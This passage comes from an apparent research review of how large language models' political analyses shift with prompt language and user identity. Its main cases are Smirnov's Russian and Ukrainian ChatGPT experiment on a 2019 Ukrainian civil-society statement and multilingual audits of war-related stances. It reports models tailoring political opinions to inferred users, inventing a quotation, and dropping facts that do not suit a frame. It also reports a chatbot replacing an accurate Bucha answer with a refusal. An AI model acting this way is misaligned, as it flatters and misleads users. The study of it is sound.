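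One objection is that "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could sound like a request to answer in that role. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt gave no role. They also point out that the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right, whereas a model that was merely following instructions should resist them more if it had strong views. The second argument is weak, because models that all played the same Republican would also have shifted more if they had started further left. The biographies in the other study are better evidence against the objection, because they only stated who the user was and the answers still changed.

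The two studies differ on which users have the larger effect. In six of the eight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues analysed, liberal users moved the answers further than conservative users did. The difference may arise because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared both groups with users described as politically neutral, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel compared them with users the prompt did not describe. If models treat an undescribed user as a progressive academic, a liberal user's answers would differ little from an undescribed user's but more from a neutral user's. The studies also used different questions and scales, so this is only a possible explanation.

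Reasoning training didn't prevent this adaptation. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, both reasoning models, changed the most when the user was a conservative Republican, although Ge and colleagues had found that reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, weren't affected by whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss. A model can calculate that two descriptions of a gamble are equivalent, but it can't show by calculation that the user's politics should be irrelevant to a question of opinion. Resistance to equivalence frames therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model's political answers will stay the same.

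### How prompt language could act as a clue about the user

If a multiple-choice format can suggest that the user is an academic, a prompt in Ukrainian could suggest that the user is from Ukraine. The four models associated nationality with political views when they judged Chinese and American authors. A model that makes the same association with users might give the answer it predicts a Ukrainian user would want.

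A clue about the user differs from a frame because it contains no information about the issue. A frame such as "unelected elites" gives a reason to judge civil society organisations harshly, whoever wrote the prompt. A clue about the user could affect the answer to any question on which that kind of user has predictable opinions. In the expectancy-value formula, a frame changes the weights on particular considerations, while a model that adapts to its user could start from the attitude it expects the user to hold and choose considerations to support it.

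A model's answer might change with the prompt language because the model is adapting to the user or because the language itself brings certain frames with it. The answers might look the same in both cases, so researchers need to vary the language and the user's identity separately. For example, they could write in Russian and say that the user works for a Ukrainian civil society organisation. The answer should move towards the one given to the Ukrainian prompt if the model is adapting to the user, and stay close to the original Russian one if the language brings the frames. Researchers could also ask the model in each language what answer the user wants to hear, as Törnberg and Schimmel did in English. Audits that assign a nationality without changing the language offer another comparison.

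The biography results give some reason to doubt that a prompt's language affects answers only as a clue about the user. Stating the user's ideology had a large effect, but characteristics from which a model would have to guess the user's politics had little. A prompt's language is more like those characteristics. Across the eight models with usable data, describing the user as Hispanic instead of white changed answers by no more than 0.04 points on average. If Spanish affected answers only by suggesting that the user was Hispanic, it should hardly change them either.

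But all the biographies were in English and described people in English-speaking countries. A prompt's language may be a stronger clue about the user than a word in a biography, especially when it points to one country in a conflict. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, also found that how much a model adapts to a user's identity may differ from how much it adapts to a stated opinion, so researchers can't estimate one from the other.

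Adaptation to the user also makes it harder to test Prediction 2, that the shift goes towards the frames common in the media of the prompt language. If a model's Russian answers resemble articles in the Russian press, the model may have learned those frames from Russian articles and reproduced them because the prompt was in Russian. It may instead have treated the prompt language as a sign that the user agrees with the Russian press, and tailored its answers to those views.

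## Experiments on one document with two prompt languages

The experiments on wording, named authors and user descriptions did not vary the language of the conversation. Smirnov varied it while keeping the document fixed. The paper includes both conversations in full, so readers can check how much the answers differ and what else differed besides the language.

### The statement and the three prompts

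Volodymyr Zelensky became president of Ukraine on 20 May 2019 after winning 73% of the vote. Within days, a group of civil society organisations criticised his first decisions in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Joint statement by civil society representatives on the first political steps*, published online. They objected to his plans to give government posts to associates of Viktor Yanukovych, the president who fled in 2014 after the mass protests known as Maidan. They also listed "red lines" he should not cross in six areas, from security to the media. These included holding a referendum on how to negotiate with Russia, delaying Ukraine's move towards the European Union and NATO, and returning the nationalised PrivatBank to its former owners. About 70 organisations and individuals signed, including think tanks, news sites, charities, an actress and a mayor.

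Smirnov chose this text because it has two well-established readings. Ukrainian and Western sources usually present such groups as watchdogs that hold a government to account. Russian state media call them "grant-eaters" who serve foreign interests and override the voters.

In January 2026, Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 a link to the English version of the statement in two separate conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In three successive prompts, Smirnov asked for a translation, then for the political meaning, and then who exactly the signatories were, whose interests they represented, and how the document differed from classic civil society appeals. Smirnov then compared the vocabulary, rhetoric, conclusions and facts in the answers.

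A later version of the paper covers more than one model. According to PulseAugur's AI-generated summary, *LLM analysis of political documents shifts with prompt language*, ChatGPT and Claude Opus both tended to delegitimise the signatories in Russian and support them in Ukrainian, to varying degrees. The transcripts discussed below come from the January experiment, which used only ChatGPT 5.2.

### How the answers framed the statement

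The table below sorts the two analyses in each language by Entman's four functions. Another reader might place some phrases differently.

| Function | Russian answers | Ukrainian answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Activists are limiting what an elected president may do | A new president may abandon the course Ukraine has followed since 2014 |
| Cause | The activists fear losing influence and access to the state | Zelensky has no political history and took office amid demands for "renewal" |
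| Moral judgement | The statement is "anti-pluralistic" and typical of "ideological supervision" | The statement restrains power from below, but in the language of an ultimatum |
| Remedy | None stated, though a classic appeal would offer dialogue and a road map | None stated beyond the signatories' own demand to keep the existing course |

In Russian, the model called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose influence did not come from elections, and concluded that their text was a "manifesto of limited sovereignty" for the elected government. In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalised, pro-Western civic elite" and wrote that after Maidan, civil society organisations had become "watchdogs" of those in power and had partly replaced weak state institutions. It concluded that the text was a declaration of "conditions of loyalty".

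The clearest difference in emphasis concerns Russia. By 2019, Russia had annexed Crimea and Ukraine had been at war in its eastern regions for five years. The Russian-language answers treat a referendum and new talks with Moscow as reasonable options that the activists wanted to forbid. The Ukrainian-language answers connect the same red lines with a fear that "peaceful populism" could turn into capitulation. Both translations of the statement call Russia an aggressor, so this consideration was available to the model in both conversations. The model used it to explain the signatories' motives only in Ukrainian, which is a change of weight in the expectancy-value formula.

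Other differences look more like changes of value. Both sets of answers mention the signatories' close ties to Western governments and donors. In the Russian answers, these ties help the organisations present themselves as an "alternative centre of legitimacy" to the elected president. In the Ukrainian answers, they protect against sharp changes in policy and reassure the country's partners. The ties count against the signatories in Russian and partly in their favour in Ukrainian, which a theory about weights alone doesn't predict.

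### How far the facts agreed

Prediction 1 is that answers in two languages agree on the facts and differ in what they stress. Smirnov reports largely this result. Both sets of answers note that the organisations mostly arose or gained strength after 2014, that Zelensky had just won 73% of the vote, that the statement lists prohibitions in several policy areas, and that its authors were also addressing Western governments.

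Smirnov lists the absence of trade unions and business associations among the signatories as a fact identified in both conversations, but it appears only in the Russian one. The Ukrainian answer describes the signatories only as an institutionalised elite rather than mass activism. The Russian answer also includes the claim that there are practically no regional organisations. Yet the signatories listed on the Ukraine Crisis Media Center's page include the Independent Media Union, the Union of Writers and several groups from Kharkiv and the Donetsk region. Neither answer names any signatories, although the prompt asked exactly who they were.

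Each conversation also contains a doubtful claim that suits its frame. In Russian, the model wrote that the document does not call for dialogue. But one of the red lines is "ignoring dialogue with civil society", and the closing lines describe "constructive dialogue" as part of how the signatories have always worked. In Ukrainian, the model quoted the signatories as writing "we are not the opposition". They had written that they were politically neutral, and the invented quotation makes them sound more conciliatory.

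Prediction 1 therefore holds for the main facts, and the model never plainly affirms a fact in one language and denies it in the other. But Smirnov didn't follow up on the omissions by asking in both languages, for example, whether any unions had signed or whether the statement mentioned dialogue. So it is unclear whether the omissions reflect a difference in emphasis or in information.

### How critical the Ukrainian answers were

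The Ukrainian conversation is more critical of the signatories than Smirnov's summary suggests. After a promise not to idealise civil society, its second analysis states that the signatories do NOT represent the whole people and are NOT neutral arbiters (capitals in the original). It describes the statement as containing veiled threats of political destabilisation and using the language of an ultimatum, not a petition. It also summarises the message to Zelensky as "you are legitimate only within the limits we recognise", which is close to what the Russian answers object to.

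Some phrases that Smirnov quotes as neutral or favourable look different in context. Smirnov contrasts "value-political interest" with the selfish motives in the Russian answers. The Ukrainian answer does use the phrase to distinguish the signatories' interest from a narrowly economic one, but a few lines earlier it says that some of them had access to power under the previous president and wanted to preserve the political system in which they had influence. Smirnov also treats "co-governance" as a term from liberal democratic theory. In the transcript, the organisations' message is "without us you do not govern the country", and they want to keep a share of power that nobody elected them to hold, which many liberal democrats would find troubling.

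The Russian and Ukrainian responses differ partly in degree. In both languages, the model described a well-connected elite that wanted to protect its own position and told an elected president what he must not do. In Russian, it treated this as proof that the signatories weren't defending democracy. In Ukrainian, it also gave them a respectable motive and described a conflict between two kinds of legitimacy, theirs and the kind Zelensky gained by winning the election. The model mentioned a similar conflict in Russian, between "electoral" and "value-based" democracy, but clearly sided with the first.

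Smirnov coded the answers alone and acknowledges that several independent coders would have made the results more reliable. Ideally, they wouldn't know which language each answer came from, but that is difficult when they have to read Russian and Ukrainian. Translating the answers into a third language first could change the tone the coders are supposed to judge.

### The model's two translations

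The model produced its own translation before each analysis, and the two translations differ in how strongly they are worded. The table gives the relevant wording in English.

| English page | Russian translation | Ukrainian translation |
|---|---|---|
| "complete lack of understanding" | "complete lack of understanding" | "lack of understanding", preceded by "in our opinion" |
| "strongly disagree" | "categorically disagree" | "resolutely disagree" |
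| Adverse effects are certain and "could be devastating" | Negative consequences are inevitable and may be devastating | There may be negative consequences |
| Crossing the red lines "will inevitably" bring instability | Instability is possible | Instability may follow |
| Closing lines on "constructive dialogue" | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The Ukrainian version also leaves out Yanukovych's name and the complaint that some appointees shared business interests with Zelensky. But it keeps some points that the Russian version drops, such as a warning about reducing dialogue with European partners.

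These differences affected at least one part of the analysis. The Russian analysis described the text as deliberately dramatised and gave three examples: the devastating consequences, the complete lack of understanding, and the categorical disagreement. All three closely follow the model's Russian translation. The first two have no equally strong equivalent in the Ukrainian translation, and the Ukrainian analysis has no section on dramatisation. The model may also have had access to the English page when it wrote both analyses, but it evidently used its translation too.

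Smirnov argues that differences in the source text can't explain the results because the model received the same English text each time. The first prompt did link to the same text, but by the second prompt the conversations contained different translations of it. These translations could be counted as part of the effect of prompt language, since they were answers to prompts in different languages, but then some of the effect might come from analysing a harsher document rather than judging the same document more harshly.

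The translations probably can't explain most of the contrast. The passage on dramatisation is one of six sections in the Russian analysis, and the main argument, that activists were overriding the voters, depends on the red lines, nearly all of which appear in both translations. An experimenter could measure how much the translations contribute by swapping them, so that the model analyses the softer text in Russian and the harsher one in Ukrainian. It would be even simpler to skip translation and paste the English text into both prompts.

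LLM translations of political texts often go further than these. The GDELT Project's *When machine translation begins to encode values* describes models that make an attack on a president sound neutral or rewrite Kremlin statements to condemn Putin. Some add explanations without marking them as additions. Human translations can also differ in content. Another English version of the statement, the Institute of Mass Information's *Civil society drew red lines not to be crossed for the president*, warns of "fatal" consequences where the text Smirnov used has "devastating" ones.

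Translations can also lean in a consistent political direction. In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) studied how three models translated controversial texts between Hebrew and English. They looked at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 tended to move texts to the left when translating into English and to the right when translating into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to the originals.

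ChatGPT-4's pattern fits Prediction 2 if Hebrew media generally describe the conflict in terms further to the right than English-language media do. It also suggests that the language a model writes in matters, not only the language of the request. But reversing the direction of translation also changes the source language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either language. The results for the other two models suggest that the lean is not an unavoidable result of changing languages.

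The politics of a text may also affect how well an LLM translates it. *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models* examined LLM translations of speeches from several parties and found that translation quality was related to the same model's perplexity before post-training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model predicts one party's speeches less well than another's, users may get a worse translation of what that party said.

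### Where the third prompt came from

Smirnov describes the prompts as free of loaded vocabulary and of cues that might favour one interpretation, but the wording of the third prompt came from ChatGPT. The model's first Russian analysis ended with two suggested follow-ups, one on who exactly the signatories were and whose interests they represented, and the other on how the document differed from classic civil society appeals. The next prompt in the Russian conversation repeats both word for word, including the final semicolon.

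In the Ukrainian conversation, the model had instead offered to compare the red lines with what Zelensky did between 2019 and 2022, or to explain why some people saw the statement as pressure and others as a defence of the state. The next prompt uses neither offer and translates the offers from the Russian conversation into Ukrainian.

Using the same prompt in both conversations was a sensible control, but the prompt isn't neutral. It presupposes that the signatories represent somebody's interests and that their statement is unusual. Those assumptions come from the Russian conversation, where the model had just accused the signatories of trying to preserve the influence of former elites. The prompt therefore brought part of that frame into the Ukrainian conversation, which may be why the second Ukrainian analysis is harsher than the first.

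If so, the prompt made the answers more alike, and the full conversations understate the effect of language. It is fairer to compare the answers to the second prompt, which asked only about political meaning. In Ukrainian, the model called the statement a classic example of restraining power from below and "not an oppositional attack". In Russian, it wrote that the statement's meaning was "not in defence of democracy". These answers differ more than the answers to the third prompt do, although the two translations had already diverged by then.

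### One conversation in each language

Smirnov ran each conversation once and acknowledges that some of the difference could be chance. If ChatGPT wrote a hostile analysis of this statement half the time in either language, a single pair of conversations would still have a one-in-four chance of producing a hostile Russian analysis and a friendlier Ukrainian one. Smirnov suggests that the three prompts provide several observations, but each answer builds on the previous ones, so a model that has just called the signatories anti-pluralistic is unlikely to praise them next.

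Repeated runs would easily show whether the difference between languages is due to chance. For example, ten conversations in each language might produce nine hostile analyses in Russian and two in Ukrainian. A gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time if language had no effect.

The later result for Claude Opus makes the shift less likely to be a peculiarity of ChatGPT. It also makes chance a somewhat less plausible explanation, since a second model could easily have moved the other way. But if the second model goes through the same conversation, the problems with the translations and the third prompt remain, and each model still needs repeated runs.

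The experiment also used only two languages, Russian and Ukrainian, so it can't show whether Russian made the analysis harsher, Ukrainian made it kinder, or both. Smirnov recommends adding English. An English answer would show which of the other two is further from the model's behaviour in the language that dominates most training data, though it wouldn't be a neutral standard, and Smirnov doesn't assume that one exists. The answers also changed language along with the prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt language from that of the answer language.

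### The same frame in English

Smirnov argues that the Russian answers echo Russian state discourse and the Ukrainian ones echo Western political science. If so, the answers shifted in the direction of Prediction 2, towards the frames common in each language's media. The Russian half of this claim is easy to examine because the Russian state broadcaster RT published an opinion piece about the same statement days after Zelensky took office.

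In RT's *West-backed think tanks threaten new Ukrainian president*, the Irish writer Danielle Ryan contrasted Zelensky's 73% of the vote with the demands of unelected think tanks, and asked who posed the real threat to democracy. This is also the main argument of ChatGPT's Russian answers. Ryan emphasized money from the American government, European governments and the billionaire George Soros much more than the Russian answers do. They mention grants and Western donors only briefly and never use the term "grant-eaters". Ryan also conceded that many of the groups had worthy aims, which the Russian answers do not.

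But the piece was in English and quoted two Western correspondents who had criticised the statement. Jonah Fisher of the BBC suggested that the groups had gone beyond what civil society can legitimately demand of a newly elected government. Gulliver Cragg of France 24 thought that the red line about ignoring dialogue was so vague that almost anything could cross it. The argument from the electoral mandate was therefore not exclusively Russian, and it was available in English. A model could have learned it from English texts and still have used it more readily when asked in Russian, so a single matching article can't show that the answers follow the Russian press.

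### Whether the difference is appropriate localisation

Smirnov considers whether the model was adapting properly to its readers. Companies routinely adjust products to the language and customs of each market. A Russian speaker might find the vocabulary of liberal democracy unfamiliar or loaded, while a Ukrainian speaker might be offended to read that elected authority outranks civil society. Smirnov doesn't decide whether such adaptation is acceptable, arguing that the experiment can't answer this normative question.

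A good analyst would give readers in Moscow and Kyiv different background and examples when explaining the statement, because those readers know different things about Maidan and about the organisations that signed it. The verdict should stay the same, because whether the signatories were defending democracy doesn't depend on who is reading about them.

Language is also a poor guide to what readers believe. RT itself put the share of Ukrainians who are native Russian speakers at 30%. Smirnov points out that Russian-speaking Ukrainians and people in the diaspora may receive the same analysis as citizens of Russia. Many of these Ukrainians and diaspora readers would reject its premises, and they didn't ask for a Russian point of view.

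Someone who reads only the Russian answer cannot tell that the same model would have described the signatories more sympathetically in Ukrainian. This weakens the argument that every analysis takes some standpoint and that one familiar to the reader is no worse than any other. Smirnov suggests telling users that answers can vary with the language, or building tools that show answers in several languages side by side. A model could also explain in either language how the statement's supporters and critics each read it. It could then still adapt its explanations to the reader without hiding the disagreement.

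### Ratings, labels and summaries

Long analyses are detailed but hard to compare, so other researchers have used tasks with simpler outputs. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025), models labelled Russian and Ukrainian posts from the messaging service Telegram. The posts stayed in their original language and only the prompt language changed, which avoids the translation problem in Smirnov's experiment. The prompts were in Russian, Ukrainian, English, Chinese, Lingala and Burmese. Professionals translated them from English, and native speakers checked that the task was the same in each language. Since every model chooses from the same labels, researchers can count how often a label changes with the prompt language. But a label reveals little about framing, because two models could give a post the same label for different reasons.

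In another test with simpler outputs, changing the prompt language made almost no difference. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) looked for bias between pairs of countries, such as the United States and China. The researchers translated their English prompts into Russian, French and Chinese with Google Translate and checked the translations for fluency and meaning. The distributions of the models' outputs differed only marginally from those in English.

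This result weighs against any general claim that a Russian prompt produces a Russian point of view. It doesn't directly contradict Smirnov's finding, since the topics, models and languages were different, and the study didn't include Ukrainian. The task may also matter. A model given set answers can choose the same one in every language, while an open request for the "political meaning" of a text leaves the choice of considerations to the model. If framing is responsible for the shift, open analyses should show more of it than fixed choices. Researchers could test this by giving the same model both tasks on the same document.

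A difference in labels isn't necessarily political either. NATO StratCom COE's *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps* found that LLM analysis in Russian scored up to 9 percentage points below analysis in English. Suppose a model labels 90% of posts correctly in English and 81% in Russian. At least 9% of the posts would then get different labels in the two languages, even if the model's errors favoured neither side. To detect a political lean, researchers have to check whether the errors mostly favour one side.

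Summaries fall somewhere between labels and full analyses. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a benchmark of 27 summarisation models, starts from the observation that a model's summary can introduce a frame that is missing from a human-written summary of the same article. Standard measures of summary quality mostly fail to detect this. The same problem could affect Smirnov's first prompt. ChatGPT's Ukrainian "translation" was partly a summary and ended with a paragraph on the essence of the statement, so the document's framing may have begun to change before Smirnov asked for an analysis.

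Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models to summarise news faithfully, from the centre, from the left or from the right. The summaries tended to drift towards the centre, although Grok 4 expressed an ideology much more readily than the others. Given this drift, the hostile tone of ChatGPT's Russian analysis is surprising, since nobody had asked it to take a side.

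One possible explanation is that what counts as centrist differs between the two languages. An analysis that is moderate by the standards of Russian-language writing about Ukrainian activists could seem hostile to a reader in Kyiv. Testing this would require a common scale, such as the one Kennedy and colleagues created by scoring every summary with the same evaluator. In a bilingual experiment, researchers would also have to check whether a model used as the evaluator judges political texts differently in Russian and Ukrainian.

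## Audits that put the same questions in many languages

Smirnov compared two long analyses of one document. In an audit, researchers instead give models a fixed list of questions or statements in several languages, with no document, and score the answers. Short answers are easy to score automatically, so researchers can test dozens of languages and repeat each question often enough to tell a real difference from chance.

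But these audits are somewhat less relevant, because few users ask a chatbot to rate a political statement on a scale, and a rating doesn't show which causes or remedies a full answer would have emphasised. An audit can show that a model's answers favour Ukraine more strongly in one language than in another, but not how the model frames the war in either. Because only the questions need translating, audits avoid one weakness of Smirnov's experiment, in which the model analysed two different translations of the source.

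### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) makes an unusually wide comparison. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times in each of 112 languages, for 67,200 ratings in total. The statements formed ten opposing pairs. In the pair on sanctions, for example, one statement was that Western sanctions against Russia are a justified response to the war, and the other was that they are unjustified. Each language's balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it can range from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to +100 (complete agreement with Russia's).

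The balance was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian. It was negative in all 112 languages, which means the three models together always leaned towards Ukraine, though to varying degrees.

Smirnov compared only Russian and Ukrainian, so he couldn't tell whether Russian made an answer harsher or Ukrainian made it kinder. Chupilkin's figures on the war suggest that Ukrainian accounts for most of the difference. When Chupilkin matched languages to the countries where they are official, the average country had a balance of −47.92. Russian was only 3 points from that average, while Ukrainian was nearly 23. Mandarin Chinese, at −42.72, was less favourable to Ukraine than Russian was.

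A 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian also counts against Prediction 6, that a faithful translation leaves the judgement unchanged. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because every statement was repeated ten times. Errors in the translations, which Chupilkin produced and checked automatically, could still explain it.

### Public opinion, UN votes and aid

Chupilkin then correlated each country's balance with three measures of its position on the war. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship.

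| Measure | Countries | Correlation with a more Russia-leaning balance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN resolutions | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 |

All three correlations have the sign that Prediction 2 implies, and the signs are the same in each of the three models. The share of variation that the two measures have in common, found by squaring the correlation, is about half for aid, a third for public opinion and 15% for UN votes.

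This supports Prediction 2 only indirectly, because the prediction is about the frames in a language's media, while opinion polls and UN votes measure what publics think and what governments do. Both probably correlate with national news coverage, but Chupilkin didn't analyse any. Chupilkin didn't examine training texts either, but suggests that wartime propaganda reached the models through them, citing research on Chinese state media.

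Countries that share a language also share a score, so 183 countries provide far fewer than 183 independent observations. Counting each group of countries with the same languages only once made the correlations slightly stronger. The published interval for the correlation with public opinion, 0.441 to 0.623, allows for variation in the statements and answers but treats the 35 countries as fixed. A conventional interval that treats them as a sample would run from about 0.29 to 0.76. The relationship is therefore probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

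### Whether weak command of small languages explains the pattern

A model that is weak in a language might give middling ratings to both sides' statements. Suppose that in a language it handles well, it rates the pro-Ukrainian statements 80 and the pro-Russian ones 30, for a balance of −50. If it misinterpreted 40% of the statements in another language and rated all of those 50, its averages would be 68 and 38, and the balance would be −30. Because every balance in the audit is negative, such errors would move the balance toward zero, which would look like sympathy for Russia.

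Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic with little written material online, had the balance closest to zero, −27.31. The country also had the most Russia-leaning score of any country, −38.25. Its official languages are Sango and French. If its score is the average of the two, French must have scored about −49, close to the average for all countries, so Sango alone would account for the country's position. Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported the country's armed forces, but poor comprehension of Sango would have produced the same score.

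Models' weak command of some languages can't explain the whole pattern. Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian are small languages too, yet the Baltic states were among the most pro-Ukrainian countries. Models handle Mandarin and Russian well, but answers in both leaned less towards Ukraine than answers in Swedish. The strongest correlation, which is with aid, also comes mainly from European and other wealthy countries whose languages have plenty of written text. Confusion is a stronger alternative explanation for some of the African and Asian countries at the Russia-leaning end, such as Mali, Laos and the Maldives.

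Another audit, *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), reports average political scores on 62 statements for each of 21 languages. Amharic scored 1.18 and Northern Sotho 1.22, both with margins of error that excluded zero, while English scored −1.10. So models don't always give neutral scores in languages with little training data. These results could still fit the confusion account, because a confused model might agree with whatever it reads, and that habit can push a score away from zero unless the statements come in opposing pairs. Chupilkin's statements are paired this way, so the habit would cancel out there, and confusion could still pull the balance to the middle.

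Researchers could settle the question by adding statements with obvious answers, such as "Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine", and checking how often the models get them right in each language. They could also look for topics on which the balance becomes positive. Random answers can raise the balance to zero but not reliably above it, whereas a real lean towards Russia could make it positive.

### Reversals in other international disputes

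On some other disputes, a model's stance does change with the prompt language. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues and translated the questions on 18 of them. Seven issues involved countries with different languages, and seven of the models could answer the translated questions. In 18 of the 49 pairings of these models and issues (36.7%), the stance differed between the two sides' languages. For instance, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claims to disputed Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

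Translating the question changed these seven models' English stances 30 times. Putting a one-sentence argument for the other side before the question changed them 27 times, although the researchers tested the argument on all 24 issues. Translation was therefore at least as effective as a counterargument. The comparison slightly favours translation, because when an issue was tested in two languages, a changed stance in either one counted.

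Some of the reversals may be noise. Alali and colleagues used three wordings per language, took the majority answer and set a high temperature. Every model gave opposing answers to different English wordings of at least one question. The machine translations also caused problems. In one Russian prompt printed in the paper, the question is roughly which side "came forward" in the war in Ukraine, with no word for "justified", although the English and Ukrainian versions have one.

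Even so, all seven models identified Ukraine as the justified side in both languages. This agrees with Chupilkin's finding that the lean towards Ukraine varied in strength but never reversed.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave models writing tasks closer to ordinary use, such as drafting a letter to the user's boss or outlining a report. The tasks covered 60 issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country. Two American models and two Chinese ones each completed 36,000 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, labelled each text as favourable, neutral or critical towards the issue. The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones for the issues about China.

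| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +35.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | +41.2 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | +42.5 |

Neutral texts were the largest group for every model in both languages, at 43 to 58%. In English, all four models, including the Chinese ones, wrote more critical texts than favourable ones. In Chinese, three of the four wrote more favourable texts than critical ones. This supports Prediction 2 more strongly than ratings do, because the models chose what to write. Across all 60 issues, the prompt language had a somewhat larger effect than the country where the developer was based. Language mattered most for many of the issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while the developer's country mattered more for most of the American issues.

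The American issues are harder to interpret because for some of them, such as closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, a text that favours the issue is unfavourable to America.

Translation may also have widened some of the gaps. "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the five China-related issues with the largest differences for GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The English phrase suggests covert manipulation, while the Chinese version means something closer to "movements for external influence", which a writer could easily treat as ordinary diplomacy. The English prompt contains a frame that the Chinese one lacks, so the difference doesn't all come from what the models learned in each language.

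### When the facts change

Prediction 1 is that answers in two languages agree on the facts but differ in what they stress. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, tested something close to this by asking GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They randomly chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflict, and asked about each 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group attacked.

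On average, the death tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. In the attacker's language, the model was also more likely to deny that an attack had happened or to describe a different one. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. Some Turkish answers described how the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) had killed 13 Turks in a cave, though the question was about a Turkish attack.

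These results contradict Prediction 1. The emphasis also changed with the language. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened, the Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew answers did, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often. The two sets of answers described different events, gave different numbers of victims and offered different reasons to care about them.

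The cause seems to be partly a lack of information. Steinert and Kazenwadel found that death tolls in Arabic news reports of the airstrikes matched the conflict database, but GPT-3.5's Arabic answers gave much higher numbers. Instead of repeating the reported toll for each attack, the model probably took figures from better-known attacks or from running totals for the whole conflict. Turkish news sources gave a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes, which could explain why the model so often gave no information about them in Turkish.

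So the media in each language may affect the facts a model gives by determining which events it has information about, even when it doesn't repeat the media's claims. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these questions were obscure. A smaller check with GPT-4, on ten airstrikes from each conflict, found the same pattern, but a current model that can search the web might give the same figure in every language.

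Most Western chatbots seem to give more stable answers to factual questions about the war in Ukraine. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots with seven questions, such as whether Ukraine staged the massacre in Bucha. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86 to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed Russian propaganda, although they sometimes presented established facts as matters of perspective.

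The other two chatbots' answers changed with the language. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation". Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. The list had only seven questions, so 29% is two answers and 86% is six. DeepSeek's figure in particular could easily change with a different list.

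Samokhodskyi also filmed Alice writing an accurate answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal. The underlying model evidently could produce the correct facts, and something the developer added removed them. In a newsroom, this would be like an editor cutting a writer's copy, rather than the writer picking up a frame from other newspapers. An audit that records only final answers can't distinguish this kind of intervention from a frame the model learned.

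### Models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found that models adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian claims less well than one adapted for Russians, which suggests that a model's answers do not simply follow its language community. They tested Google's Gemma 3 and three models built from it by other developers: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. They gave each model two opposing positions on each of ten disputed subjects and had it assign a probability to each position. The prompts were in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with analytical and conversational versions.

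When the analytical prompts were in Russian, Lapa gave the position that contradicted Russian propaganda an average probability of 50.5%, compared with 70% for the original Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. Lapa was below the four-model average in all three languages, by 9.5 percentage points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian.

The largest disagreement was over the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime" that needs "denazification". In Russian, Saiga gave the position opposing this claim 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Both models listed much the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. But Saiga described the arguments for the Russian claim as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate historical arguments. The models weighed similar facts differently, as Prediction 1 describes, although this difference was between two models in one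 language.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's developers trained it mainly on literature and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's Russian texts may have included journalism that rebuts official claims. They didn't examine either model's training data, and one Russian-adapted model can't represent all of them. But writing in a language includes the arguments of a government's critics as well as the government's own, so Prediction 2 has to concern the frames a model learned in that language, which may differ from those of the country's dominant media.

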